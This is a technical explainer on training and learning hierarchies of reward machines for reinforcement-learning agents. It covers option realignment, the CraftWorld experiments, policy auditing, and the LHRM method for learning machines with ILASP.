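The last part of the loop realigns the option stack with the call stack, which matters when the hierarchy has started a call that the agent did not choose. For implementing this step, the written description in the appendix is a better guide than the printed pseudocode. The description adds options only for the missing calls, whereas the pseudocode begins at the last call that already has an option and would add that option again.

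The loop also works on a flat machine, where all the root's options are formula options and the option stack never contains more than one entry. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' released code includes example configurations for training on MILKBUCKET and BOOKQUILL in both flat and hierarchical form. The code uses "hierarchy of subgoal automata", an older name for a hierarchy of reward machines.

### An episode that goes to plan

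In the first episode, the agent completes every option it chooses. It first chooses PAPER, then turns right and moves forward twice to reach the sugarcane. These first steps come from the appendix by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, and the later step counts continue the example.

| Step | Label | State afterwards | Options that end | New entries in the machines' buffers | Option stack for the next step |
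|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | b₀ | – | – | PAPER, sugarcane |
| 3 | {sugarcane} | p₁ | sugarcane | PAPER: sugarcane, 3 steps | PAPER, workbench |
| 7 | {workbench} | b₁ | workbench, PAPER | PAPER: workbench, 4 steps; BOOK: PAPER, 7 steps | LEATHER, rabbit |
| 12 | {rabbit} | ℓ₁ | rabbit | LEATHER: rabbit, 5 steps | LEATHER, workbench |
| 16 | {workbench} | b₃ | workbench, LEATHER | LEATHER: workbench, 4 steps; BOOK: LEATHER, 9 steps | table |
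| 19 | {table} | b_A | table | BOOK: table, 3 steps | – |

On the steps in between, the label is empty and the agent only adds to the shared buffer and trains the formula networks.

At step 3, the formula option ends because the hierarchy state has changed from b₀ to p₁. PAPER continues because the call stack now contains the call from b₀ to b₁. At step 7, both options end because the workbench completes PAPER and empties the call stack. The same seven steps therefore produce two training entries for PAPER's network and one for BOOK's.

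### An episode that takes a different turn

In the second episode, the agent starts in the same place but chooses LEATHER. On its way to the rabbit, it crosses the cell with the sugarcane.

| Step | Label | State afterwards | Options that end | New entries in the machines' buffers | Option stack for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | b₀ | – | – | LEATHER, rabbit |
| 4 | {sugarcane} | p₁ | rabbit and LEATHER, both interrupted | none | PAPER, workbench |
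| 8 | {workbench} | b₁ | workbench, PAPER | PAPER: workbench, 4 steps; BOOK: PAPER, 8 steps | LEATHER, rabbit |

The label {sugarcane} starts PAPER, so the hierarchy moves to p₁ with one open call, from b₀ to b₁. The formula option "rabbit" ends because the hierarchy state has changed. LEATHER ends too, because the call stack contains no call to it. Neither option has reached its goal, so the agent doesn't store them.

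The option stack is now empty, but the call stack contains PAPER. Realignment adds a PAPER option to the option stack and treats it as if the agent had chosen it at step 0, although the agent actually chose LEATHER then. When the agent reaches the workbench at step 8, PAPER succeeds and BOOK's buffer gets an entry for it.

In a higher hierarchy, an interruption may affect only part of the stack. Take CAKE again, at the point where the batter is ready. The agent has chosen the milk before the sugar and is heading for the iron when it steps on the sugarcane. Working backwards through the stack gives this result:

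| Option | Is its call on the call stack after {sugarcane}? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| reach the iron | not a call option, but the hierarchy state has changed | ends |
| BUCKET | no | ends |
| MILKBUCKET | no | ends |
| MILKBUCKETSUGAR | yes | continues |

The agent then adds SUGAR below MILKBUCKETSUGAR. SUGAR takes its starting point and number of steps from MILKBUCKET, the highest option that ended. The choice at the top stays, because the agent is still making sweetened milk and has only changed the order.

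### Why the machine advances whatever the agent intended

The hierarchy moved to PAPER even though the agent was pursuing the rabbit, because the hierarchy defines the task, and the task depends only on what happens in the environment. Both episodes begin with the same events, first the sugarcane and then the workbench. If the hierarchy had stayed in b₀ in the second episode because the agent had chosen LEATHER, the same trace would have led to two different states, and the agent could have earned different rewards for the same behaviour. An agent trained without options, for instance with counterfactual experience on the flat machine, makes no such choices for the hierarchy to take into account.

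In Parr and Russell's hierarchical abstract machines, by contrast, a called machine controls the agent's behaviour until it stops. An agent that had chosen a leather machine of this kind could cross the sugarcane and continue to the rabbit.

An agent with a hierarchy of reward machines must be able to interrupt what it is doing. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that the original hierarchical abstract machines don't support interruption, but Andre and Russell added it in 2000 in programmable hierarchical abstract machines, along with other features of programming languages.

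Interruptions can continue after training. The network for the goal "rabbit" learns the shortest way to the rabbit, and its target doesn't change if the agent starts PAPER on the way. If the sugarcane is on a shortest path, the trained policy may walk over it every time. The agent then has to finish the paper first, even if the rabbit is one step away. In the one-layer option method, the penalty for a wrong transition can teach the policy to go around the sugarcane.

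A designer could prevent this particular interruption by changing the specification, for example by making the root require the leather first. But that change would rule out making the paper first, which may be faster in other grids.

### Learning from options the agent never chose

Realignment produces training data for the root from steps that would otherwise provide none. In the second episode, the agent chose LEATHER, but BOOK's buffer gets the entry "chose PAPER in b₀, finished after 8 steps". If the best estimate in b₁ is again 0.9, the target for choosing PAPER is 0.99⁸ × 0.9 ≈ 0.83. This resembles hindsight experience replay, except that the agent relabels its choice of machine instead of its goal.

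Realignment is particularly useful when the root strongly prefers one option. An agent that nearly always chooses LEATHER would otherwise learn about PAPER only when it occasionally chose PAPER at random. With realignment, it also learns about PAPER whenever it starts that option by accident and ends up making paper.

The entry differs slightly from what a deliberate choice would have produced. The route towards the rabbit took four steps, while going directly to the sugarcane took three in the first episode, so the target is 0.83 instead of 0.84. In a deterministic grid, this kind of error can only make an option look slower than it is, because an agent that aims for the sugarcane from the start and follows an optimal formula policy never needs more steps than one that finds it by accident. A longer detour would produce a larger error.

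Realignment covers only calls that are still open after the label. Suppose the agent is in the initial state of COMPASS and chooses the iron, but reaches the second material first. The machine advances and the iron option ends. A call to the leaf never stays on the call stack, so realignment adds nothing, and COMPASS's buffer gets no entry for the second material. The formula networks still learn from these steps through the shared buffer.

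Training is more complicated when a label satisfies several alternatives in the context of a call. In the box of coloured balls, a call might have the context "red or green", which gives the agent two options. If the label {red, green} starts the call, the entry on the call stack contains both alternatives, but each option has only one. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest picking one option at random, or remembering both and later giving them the same update.

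### Why the agent stores only successful options

The formula networks learn from every step, but a machine's buffer stores an option only if the option reached its goal. This is because all levels learn at the same time, so the outcome of the same choice keeps changing, which can make training unstable. For example, BOOK's network estimates the value of choosing PAPER, but early in training the agent can hardly find the sugarcane, and later it goes there directly.

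Suppose that one in five early attempts at PAPER succeeds, and that successful attempts have a target of 0.84 and failed ones a target of 0. The average is then about 0.17. This estimate is far too low once the agent has learned to make paper reliably, but the old entries would still be in the buffer. BOOK's buffer holds 10,000 entries and gets three per completed book, so replacing them all would take more than 3,000 completed episodes.

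Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave out the failures, so the higher levels are trained as if the options below them always succeeded. In 2019, Levy and colleagues had similarly trained each level of a hierarchy as if the levels below it were already optimal.

The remedy is only partial, because a successful option may still have been very slow. If the agent wanders for 200 steps before it finishes the paper, the entry has a target of 0.99²⁰⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.12, compared with 0.84 for the seven-step route. Such entries also stay in the buffer until newer ones replace them. Leaving out failures also means that the higher levels don't learn how often an option fails, so they can underestimate its risk.

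## Judging the trained policy

Training on a hierarchy takes more networks and bookkeeping than training on a flat machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested whether the extra work is worthwhile by giving their agents handcrafted machines, which left only the policies to learn. The hierarchy helped on long tasks in grids with lava and made little difference elsewhere. However, their score counts only completed tasks, so it doesn't measure the time an agent wastes because its options don't account for what comes next.

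### The comparison on handcrafted machines

The experiments use four versions of CraftWorld:

| Grid | Size | Lava | Objects of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| open plan | 7 × 7 | none | one |
| open plan with lava | 7 × 7 | one cell, placed at random | one |
| four rooms | 13 × 13 | none | one or two |
| four rooms with lava | 13 × 13 | one fixed cell per room, in line with its doors | one or two |

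Each experiment had five runs, and each run used its own set of ten random grids. An agent trained for 100,000 episodes in the open-plan grids or 200,000 in the four-room grids, with at most 1,000 steps per episode. Every 100 episodes, a test without random exploration measured the average undiscounted return. The agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so this average is the share of test episodes in which it completed the task.

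Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- the hierarchy with options;
- the smallest equivalent flat machine with options;
- the same flat machine with counterfactual experience (CRM), which reuses each step for every machine state.

The main results come from the four-room grids with lava. The hierarchy and the flat machine with options converged at a similar rate on MILKBUCKET, but the hierarchy converged faster on BOOKQUILL and CAKE. CRM was slower than the option methods. The results are learning curves without convergence times, so they show which method was faster but not exactly by how much.

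Both option methods use the same policies for reaching the iron, the cow and so on, and differ only in how they learn to choose among them. With a flat machine, the agent gets a reward only for the last option, and the network has to pass its value back through every earlier choice. In a hierarchy, each called machine has its own reward for finishing, so the chains are shorter:

| Task | Choices before the reward, flat machine | Longest chain in any machine of the hierarchy |
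|---|---|---|
| MILKBUCKET | 3 | 2 |
| BOOKQUILL | 8 | 3 |
| CAKE | 9 | 3 |

Lava makes long chains much harder to learn. Suppose an untrained agent picks at random at each stage between one useful option and one that leads into the lava. On average, it gets through three stages once in eight attempts, but through nine stages only once in 512.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute CRM's slower progress to its lack of subtasks with their own rewards. The exploration schedule may also have contributed. In CraftWorld, CRM's share of random actions fell to 10% over 100 million steps, while each formula policy's share fell to 10% over 2 million of its own steps.

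### Where the hierarchy did not help

In grids without lava, the agent can reach the goal whichever options it chooses, because every option completes some part of the task and 1,000 steps is plenty of time even if it chooses them in a poor order. Learning to choose well therefore hardly affects the score.

The hierarchy also had little advantage where rewards were easy to find. The open-plan grid with lava is small, and in the box of coloured balls, the balls come to the agent, so even a poor policy can finish the task if the episode is long enough. CRM performed almost as well as the option methods in the small grids.

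In one case the hierarchy converged later than the flat machine, because the buffers at its higher levels take longer to fill before training can start. The flat machine's buffer for BOOK gains five entries per completed book, so it reaches the required 1,000 after 200 books, while the buffer for the hierarchy's root needs 334. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did not see this delay in the harder tasks.

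These results support using a hierarchy when a task is long, rewards are rare and a wrong choice can end the episode. They are weaker evidence about new environments, because the agents were tested on the same ten grids they had trained on.

### Options that ignore what comes next

Suppose an office has two coffee points. The nearer one is 3 steps from the agent but 12 steps from the office. The farther one is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each completed subtask or task, the values are:

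| Coffee point | Value for the option "get the coffee" | Steps for the whole task | Return for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearer | 0.9² = 0.81 | 15 | 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 |
| farther | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 9 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |

The coffee option earns its reward when the agent gets the coffee, so its best policy is to go to the nearer point. The delivery option then takes the shortest route from there. The higher-level policy has no other option to choose. The combined policy is recursively optimal, meaning that it solves each subtask as well as possible when that subtask is considered separately. It is not globally optimal, because another policy earns almost twice as much on the whole task.

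Furelos-Blanco and colleagues aim for recursively optimal policies, but say their neural networks may only approximate them. They leave globally optimal policies to future work.

Their score cannot reflect this loss, because the agent gets an undiscounted return of 1 for completing the task by either route. In CraftWorld, the agent can choose the wrong object only in the four-room grids, where there may be two objects of the same kind. The hierarchy also had its clearest advantage in these grids.

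The running robot had a different form of the problem. It completed fewer laps with the one-layer option method than with CRM because the options made it run at full speed until it reached each turning point, so it overshot. With CRM, it learned to slow down beforehand.

A designer can fix the coffee example by defining a separate event for each coffee point. The agent then has two options, and the higher-level policy can learn that the farther point leads to a faster delivery. This works for a short list of places, but it would not help the robot, whose problem is its speed on arrival.

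### Does storing only successes hide the risk of failure?

The higher levels train only on successful options, so they can underestimate the risk of failure. In tasks with lava, this effect depends on whether the agent steps into the lava deliberately or by accident.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say that dead ends place a demand on both kinds of option. Formula options must avoid the dead ends themselves, and call options must avoid choosing options that lead to rejecting states. The training rules support both:

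- When a step leads into lava, the formula networks for all other goals get a target of 0, so they learn to go around it.
- When the agent deliberately chooses the option "reach the lava" and gets there, the option has reached its goal. The machine's buffer stores it with a target of 0, and the network learns not to choose it.

Accidents are different because the networks that choose between options do not learn from them. If the agent chooses "reach the sugarcane" and steps into lava on the way, both that option and the call to PAPER fail, so neither PAPER's buffer nor BOOK's gets an entry. The sugarcane network still learns from the step.

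Suppose a machine offers two ways to finish. One takes 5 steps but ends in lava 40% of the time, while the other takes 10 steps and always succeeds. With the higher-level discount factor of 0.99, the estimates are:

| Option | Estimate from successes only | True value |
|---|---|---|
| fast but risky | 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 | 0.6 × 0.96 ≈ 0.58 |
| slow but safe | 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91 | 0.91 |

The agent prefers the risky option, and more training of the same kind would not change its mind.

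In CraftWorld, an action always has the same effect, so a well-trained formula policy can avoid lava completely and the bias matters mainly during training. The bias can persist after training where some risk is unavoidable, such as on a slippery floor. The published scores do not separate these cases, because an agent gets 0 whether it runs out of time or dies.

### Letting the next subtask set the target

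One remedy for short-sighted options is to consider the value of what follows a subtask when choosing how to complete it. *T4NMTD*, a method that Miao, Lu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, does this for tasks written in the temporal logic LTLf.

The method translates the formula into an automaton and groups its edges by event, so that all edges that require coffee, for example, belong to one subtask. An edge that mentions two events belongs to two subtasks. The number of subtasks is at most twice the number of events, however many edges the automaton has. The subtasks train in parallel, each with its own policy and its own copy of the environment. Training on a subtask often starts where another subtask has just ended, so the policy learns from situations it will face later.

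With ordinary options, the target has no future term once the option reaches its goal. Miao and colleagues add one, taken from the value network of the subtask that the agent would choose next. They call this policy intervention. In the coffee example, leaving out any extra rewards along the way, the target for the step onto each coffee point becomes:

nearer: 0.9 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.28

farther: 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66

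Discounting these back to the start gives returns of 0.23 and 0.43 for the whole task. The policy for getting coffee now goes to the farther point.

The experiments covered two tasks in each of four environments, with ten runs per task. The table gives the success rates for both tasks:

| Environment | T4NMTD | One-layer option method | One learner per automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| coloured balls | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
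| running robot | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| race car | 100%, 100% | 40%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| frozen lake | 100%, 100% | 10%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

T4NMTD needed between 0.8 and 4.9 million steps. When Miao and colleagues removed policy intervention, performance fell on all the tasks, which is the most direct evidence that the intervention helps.

The comparison with the one-layer option method is less certain. Miao and colleagues applied their own form of reward shaping to all the methods, and Toro Icarte and colleagues had found that a different form made the option method worse. Miao and colleagues' shaping also gives successful and failed final states different potentials, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not apply.

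T4NMTD does not guarantee a globally optimal policy either. It chooses the next subtask from a table that contains the automaton state but not the agent's position. If the agent has to fetch coffee and mail in either order, the table ranks the same order highest wherever the agent starts. In a hierarchy of reward machines, the network that chooses the next subtask also receives an observation of the environment. The learning curves in *T4NMTD* measure how much of the task the agent completed, so they do not show how close its routes were to the shortest ones.

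Adding policy intervention to a hierarchy would make its policies harder to reuse. If the workbench network that PAPER and LEATHER share had to prepare the agent for the next subtask, it would need the hierarchy state as an input, because the agent may have to go to the rabbit, sugarcane or table next.

### Options first, ordinary training afterwards

Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, use options only at the start of training and test this on three Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, for example, the player should climb to the top of the screen but can also score points by punching enemies on the way.

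The method has three stages:

1. Train each option separately in a modified game. For the option "ascend", the designers removed the coconuts and rewarded the agent for reaching certain positions.
2. Let logical rules choose among the options, based on the positions of objects, while a neural network learns to play from the screen. A gate mixes the two. If the gate gives the rules a weight of 0.7, and the rules and the network would climb with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent climbs with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.
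3. Remove the rules and the options, and continue training the network on the ordinary game.

The last stage can correct short-sighted behaviour, because the network is now trained on the return of the whole game. But this helps only if the return measures the right thing, and in *Kangaroo* it does not:

| Agent | Average score | Reached the third floor |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training (PPO, a standard algorithm) | 14,592 | 0% |
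| PPO with object positions as extra input | 14,247 | 0% |
| neural network in place of the logical rules | 10,601 | 0% |
| rules and options alone | 2,238 | 30% |
| rules, options and network together | 5,351 | 60% |

The agents with the three highest scores stayed in a corner and punched enemies. The method in the last row would look like a failure if we judged it by score alone.

After the last stage, the average score in *Kangaroo* rose to 131,842. In *Donkey Kong* it reached 216,793, compared with 4,536 for ordinary PPO, although the results varied widely. The gain over ordinary PPO was smaller in *Seaquest*, from 3,247 to 4,759, and the pretrained network scored only 1,802 before the last stage. Ye and colleagues suggest that the rules or options for that game may have been poor. They report the floors reached only for agents before the last stage, so the success rates do not show whether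 the best-scoring *Kangaroo* agent still climbed as intended.

These rules choose an option from the current situation and, unlike a reward machine, do not record which stages of the task are complete. A similar method for BOOK could first train with the option stack, then train a single policy that takes the environment and hierarchy states as input. The experiments did not test this method.

### Auditing a policy

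A designer can test the finished policy in four steps to find out whether failures come from the specification, the options or the choice between them. A single success rate does not separate these causes.

The hierarchy can serve as a monitor when testing the trained policy. With learning and random exploration switched off, the tester passes the label of every step to the hierarchy and records the hierarchy state, the option stack, the number of steps and the outcome. The grids should be new to the agent. In CraftWorld, repeating a test in the same grid adds no information, because the same policy produces the same run. If the agent succeeds in all of 300 randomly chosen new grids, its failure rate in such grids is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

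**2. Count failures by hierarchy state.** When a run fails, use the state before the last label, since the rejecting state does not show what the agent was doing. Divide by the number of times the agent entered each state, because it reaches some states less often than others. For BOOK, part of the result for 1,000 grids might look like this:

| State | Times entered | Ended in lava | Ran out of time | Failure rate |
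|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ (nothing made) | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 1% |
| p₁, called from b₀ | 600 | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| ℓ₁, called from b₀ | 390 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| b₁ (paper made) | 594 | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| b₂ (leather made) | 386 | 39 | 0 | 10% |

In b₂, the agent has just left the workbench and is looking for sugarcane. It uses the same sugarcane network in b₀, where failures are rare, so the network has probably had too little training on routes that start at the workbench. Extra training episodes could begin there. These counts also show risks that the higher levels don't learn about when they train only on successes.

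**3. The policy can be compared with a baseline trained on the product.** A 7 × 7 grid has 49 cells and the agent can face four directions, so BOOK has at most 49 × 4 × 8 = 1,568 combinations of position, direction and unfinished hierarchy state. This is small enough for tabular Q-learning to find an optimal policy for one grid. The comparison should use the number of steps or the discounted return, because the undiscounted return doesn't show when a route is slow.

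A third policy, the best one that uses options, helps to explain any difference between the trained policy and the optimal one. On a small grid, a program can calculate it by finding the best policy for each option and then the best choices among the options. In the coffee example, the optimal policy takes 9 steps and the best policy with options takes 15. If the trained agent takes 18, more training can save at most 3 of the 9 extra steps. The other 6 come from using options, and saving those steps requires different events or a different training method.

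**4. Separate specification faults from learning faults.** Someone has to judge a sample of runs without seeing the hierarchy's verdict. Comparing the two verdicts narrows down the cause:

| Hierarchy | Person | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | failure | specification or event detector |
| does not accept | success | specification or event detector |
| does not accept | failure | learning, if the baseline succeeds in the same grid |

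If the designer forgot the lava edge in b₃, a run in which the agent touches lava there and then reaches the table belongs in the first row. A run that gathers both materials before making anything may belong in the second row. To tell a faulty specification from a faulty detector, the designer can write down the true events and rerun the hierarchy on them. If the verdict is then right, the detector was at fault.

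If the baseline fails too, the grid may be impossible to solve, for example because lava surrounds the table, or the hierarchy may contain a trap. If only the trained agent fails, the designer can replace its formula policies with exact shortest routes around the lava. If the failures stop, the formula networks need more training. Otherwise, the fault is in the networks that choose among the options.

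## Learning the hierarchy from experience

So far, a designer has written every machine by hand. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider this impractical and propose LHRM ("learning hierarchies of reward machines"), which learns the machines and the policies together. After each step, the agent finds out only whether it has completed the task, failed it or done neither. LHRM works out the machine from the labels the agent has seen, so nobody has to tell the agent how to make a book.

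### What the learner starts with

LHRM trains on several tasks and several grids at once. In CraftWorld, thirteen tasks and ten grids give 130 combinations. LHRM learns one hierarchy per task from traces in all the grids, which makes the hierarchy less likely to include a pattern that happens to hold in only one grid.

To learn the root machine of a task, LHRM needs:

- the traces collected so far, sorted into goal, dead-end and incomplete traces;
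- the set of events;
- the machines it has already learned at lower levels, and a list of those the root may call (by default, all of them);
- the level of the task, which is the height of its root;
- the largest number of alternatives that a formula may have.

These inputs still require some design work. Somebody has to program the test for whether the book is finished, even if nobody writes down the steps. The levels are also a substantial hint. If the learner knows that BOOK is at level 2, it knows that BOOK's parts are among the seven tasks at level 1.

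### The curriculum

LHRM begins with the tasks at level 1 and moves up once the agent performs them well. For every task i and grid j, it keeps a running average R of the agent's return r, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise:

Rᵢⱼ ← βRᵢⱼ + (1 − β) r, with β = 0.99

The score cᵢⱼ = 1 − Rᵢⱼ measures how badly the agent is doing. Before each episode, LHRM picks a task and then a grid with these probabilities:

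P(task i) = maxⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σₖ maxₗ cₖₗ

P(grid j, given task i) = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ

Suppose there are two tasks and two grids. PAPER has averages of 0.9 and 0.6, so its scores are 0.1 and 0.4. LEATHER has an average of 0.8 in both grids, so both its scores are 0.2. The highest scores for the two tasks are 0.4 and 0.2, so LHRM picks PAPER with probability 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%. If it picks PAPER, it then picks the second grid with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. PAPER in the second grid, the combination with the lowest average, therefore gets more than half of the episodes.

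The next level opens when the lowest average among the levels opened so far exceeds 0.85 in CraftWorld, or 0.75 in the box of coloured balls. An average that starts at 0 takes 189 consecutive successes to pass 0.85. Because the lowest average must pass the threshold, one difficult grid can delay all the higher tasks, but the machines and policies those tasks build on are reliable by the time they start.

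### How ILASP finds a machine

The search for a machine is the job of ILASP, an inductive logic programming system. Such a system receives background rules, examples and a list of permitted rules, and looks for a selection of the permitted rules that explains all the examples. LHRM translates each trace into logical facts. The trace {sugarcane}, { }, {workbench} becomes:

```
step(0). step(1). step(2). last(2).
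label(sugarcane, 0). label(workbench, 2).
```

The background rules describe how a hierarchy processes a trace, and they include the machines from lower levels. Each permitted rule either adds an edge with a call or attaches an event or a negated event to an edge. The selected rules must lead to "accept" and not "reject" for a goal trace, "reject" and not "accept" for a dead-end trace, and neither for an incomplete trace.

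This encoding has no call stack, which would take a lot of computation to represent. Because the whole trace is known in advance, ILASP can evaluate the lower machines first. For instance, it finds that PAPER succeeds between steps 0 and 3, then uses this result to evaluate BOOK.

Extra constraints exclude machines that make no sense, such as non-deterministic ones. Another speeds up the search by excluding cycles, but it also rules out some useful machines. For example, LHRM could not learn the version of PAPER in which a river washes the sugarcane away, because that machine has an edge back to its initial state.

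LHRM searches for the root with the fewest states. It starts with three (initial, accepting and rejecting) and adds one whenever ILASP finds no machine of the current size that classifies every trace correctly. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did not minimise the number of edges, to save time, so a learned root can have unnecessary edges. In the open-plan grids without lava, the learned BOOK roots had 5.8 edges on average, compared with five in the handwritten one.

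### A counterexample forces a revision

LHRM learns the first machine for a task only after the agent has completed the task 25 times, or 150 times for tasks above level 1 that build on others. It then gives the ten shortest goal traces to ILASP. From then on, it learns a new machine whenever the current one misclassifies a trace.

PAPER requires the sugarcane and then the workbench, and learning it could go like this:

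| Traces given to ILASP | Smallest machine that fits | Next counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ten goal traces | accept on the workbench | {workbench}, which is incomplete |
| the same and {workbench} | accept on the sugarcane | {sugarcane}, which is incomplete |
| the same and {sugarcane} | sugarcane, then workbench | none |

Every goal trace contains a visit to the workbench, so the first machine accepts all ten goal traces. But it also accepts a trace in which the agent visits the workbench empty-handed, which the environment still counts as incomplete. The second machine corrects this error but makes a similar one. After the second counterexample, no three-state machine fits the traces. From its initial state, such a machine can only accept or reject on a single label, and neither the sugarcane nor the workbench is enough to complete the task. LHRM adds a fourth state, and ILASP finds the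 right machine.

In this example, LHRM calls ILASP four times, including the failed attempt with three states. This matches the published counts for the four-room grids without lava, where all five runs learned PAPER from ten goal traces and two incomplete ones, with four calls to ILASP.

Dead-end traces correct machines in the same way. The handwritten BOOK root had no edge for lava once the agent had made both the paper and the leather. If a learned root had this gap and the agent touched lava at that stage, the hierarchy would fail to reject the resulting dead-end trace. ILASP would then have to add the missing edge, and the determinism constraint would ensure that this edge and the edge for the table could not both apply at the same step. But LHRM finds the gap only if the agent touches lava at that stage during training.

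### Learning times in CraftWorld and WaterWorld

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested LHRM in the four versions of CraftWorld and in WaterWorld. WaterWorld is a box in which twelve balls in six colours move in straight lines at constant speed. Its nine tasks require the agent to touch balls of particular colours in a given order. The simplest tasks require two colours, such as red and then green, and the hardest requires two sequences of three colours, which can be completed in either order. In the version with dead ends, the agent must also avoid two balls of a seventh colour.

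LHRM learned all the machines in every run. The table gives the average time ILASP needed for the full set of tasks, excluding policy training. In the last column, each root could call only the machines it needs.

| Environment | All lower machines callable | Only the needed machines callable |
|---|---|---|
| CraftWorld, open plan | 1,009.8 seconds | about 177 seconds |
| CraftWorld, open plan with lava | 1,622.6 seconds | about 219 seconds |
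| CraftWorld, four rooms | 1,031.6 seconds | about 195 seconds |
| CraftWorld, four rooms with lava | 1,476.8 seconds | about 270 seconds |
| WaterWorld without dead ends | 35.4 seconds | 24.9 seconds |
| WaterWorld with dead ends | 67.0 seconds | 42.9 seconds |

Dead ends increase learning time because they add an event, require edges to a rejecting state, and produce more traces to classify. The size of the grid hardly affects learning time, since ILASP's input consists of labels and doesn't include the map.

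The highest tasks in the hierarchy are not the slowest to learn. In the open-plan grids without lava, CAKE took 75 seconds, while the lower-level tasks MAP and BOOK took 549 and 191 seconds. MAP and BOOK can each be completed in two orders, but CAKE is a simple sequence of three stages.

Restricting which machines can be called made learning five to seven times faster in CraftWorld and about 1.5 times faster in WaterWorld. A root for MAP needs five calls. If each can go to any of the seven machines at level 1 or to the leaf, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 ways to assign them. With only PAPER, COMPASS and the leaf, there are 3⁵ = 243. Without the restriction, every machine that LHRM learns makes the search for later ones slower. Supplying the list of callable machines by hand requires already knowing most of how the task splits up, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave automatic selection to future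 work.

A late counterexample can also disrupt tasks that the agent has already learned. In WaterWorld, performance on the hardest task fell suddenly when LHRM learned a new machine for one of the tasks below it. The curriculum resets a task's averages to 0 after each revision of its machine, so the hardest task was suspended until the lower task's averages had recovered. The learning curve counts a suspended task as a return of 0, so the fall doesn't mean that the agent had forgotten how to do the hardest task.

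### Exploring with learned options

Collecting 150 goal traces for a new task is hard if the agent moves at random, especially near lava. LHRM therefore lets the agent explore with the options it has already learned. The agent picks an option from a lower machine at random, follows that option's policy until the option ends, and then picks another. For MILKBUCKET, it might make a bucket and then go to the cow, which completes the task.

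In the four-room grids with lava, the agent collected the traces for MILKBUCKET in about 690 episodes. With basic actions alone, it needed about 88,600, or 128.1 times as many, and only two of the five runs collected enough traces to learn a machine. None of the five runs learned BOOK or MAP, so the agent never reached the tasks at levels 3 and 4. Using basic actions alone took an average of 53.1 times as many episodes in the open-plan grids with lava and 10.1 times as many in WaterWorld with dead ends.

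Options saved few episodes where there were no dead ends, since an agent that wanders for 1,000 steps will probably come across everything it needs. In the open-plan grids, they still produced shorter goal traces. For MAP, the traces given to ILASP had about 30 labels instead of 40, and total learning time fell from 2,753 seconds to 1,010, probably because a short trace has fewer irrelevant events for ILASP to process.

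The released code includes a version that explores only with options, not basic actions. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that its results differed little from those of the standard version.

### Comparison with flat learners

Several earlier methods learn a single flat machine from traces. JIRP, from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses a solver for logical constraints to find the smallest machine that fits the traces. DeepSynth, by Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), uses program synthesis, and LRM, by Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), uses discrete optimisation. LHRM can also learn a flat machine if it has no other machines to call.

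MILKBUCKET requires iron, a station and the cow, in that order. The average results in the open-plan grids without lava were:

| Method | Time | States | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHRM, hierarchy (root only) | 1.5 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| LHRM, flat | 3.2 seconds | 4 | 3 |
| JIRP | 17.1 seconds | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSynth | 325.6 seconds | 13.4 | 93.2 |
| LRM | 347.5 seconds | 4 | 14 |

The advantage of the hierarchy over flat LHRM is smaller than it looks, because the hierarchy's time excludes the 0.9 seconds it took to learn the BUCKET machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also gave LRM some help by setting its maximum number of states to that of the smallest correct machine.

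For three harder tasks, BOOK, BOOKQUILL and CAKE, LHRM learned hierarchies in a few minutes at most, while no method learned an informative flat machine for any of them within the two-hour limit. DeepSynth produced machines for these tasks, but they were large and barely reflected the structure of the task. In WaterWorld, all the flat learners ran out of time on the tasks that combine two colour sequences in either order. LHRM needed about 5 seconds when the sequences had two colours each and 15 seconds when they had three.

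A flat learner has to learn a larger machine and rediscover the steps for making paper wherever they occur. JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM are at a further disadvantage in WaterWorld because the edges of the machines they learn carry full labels instead of formulas.

These results support learning a hierarchy when simpler tasks are available to learn first. They are weaker evidence for doing so when the designer has only one long task, because LHRM trained on BUCKET before MILKBUCKET, and someone had to choose the smaller tasks and assign their levels.

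### How learned machines go wrong

The 93 edges in DeepSynth's machine result from overfitting. DeepSynth and LRM learn a machine that predicts which label can come next. In CraftWorld, the agent can encounter almost any object at any time, so the next label carries little information about the task, and the machine fits coincidences in the traces. For example, if the agent often passed the wheat on its way to the cow, the machine may have a state for it.

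Methods that look for the smallest machine can make the opposite mistake and overgeneralise. Suppose the task is to fetch a key and then the coffee, which is in a room that the key unlocks. The agent never reaches the coffee without the key, so a machine that checks only for the coffee classifies every trace correctly. But this machine doesn't guide the agent to the key, and in a building where the room is open, it would reward the agent for skipping the key. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem that several machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on label sequences that the environment does not permit.

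LHRM timed out in every version of CraftWorld when it learned its first machine from a single goal trace instead of the ten shortest of many. The agent's first successful trace is usually long and includes many irrelevant objects, which ILASP cannot distinguish from the relevant ones using that trace alone.

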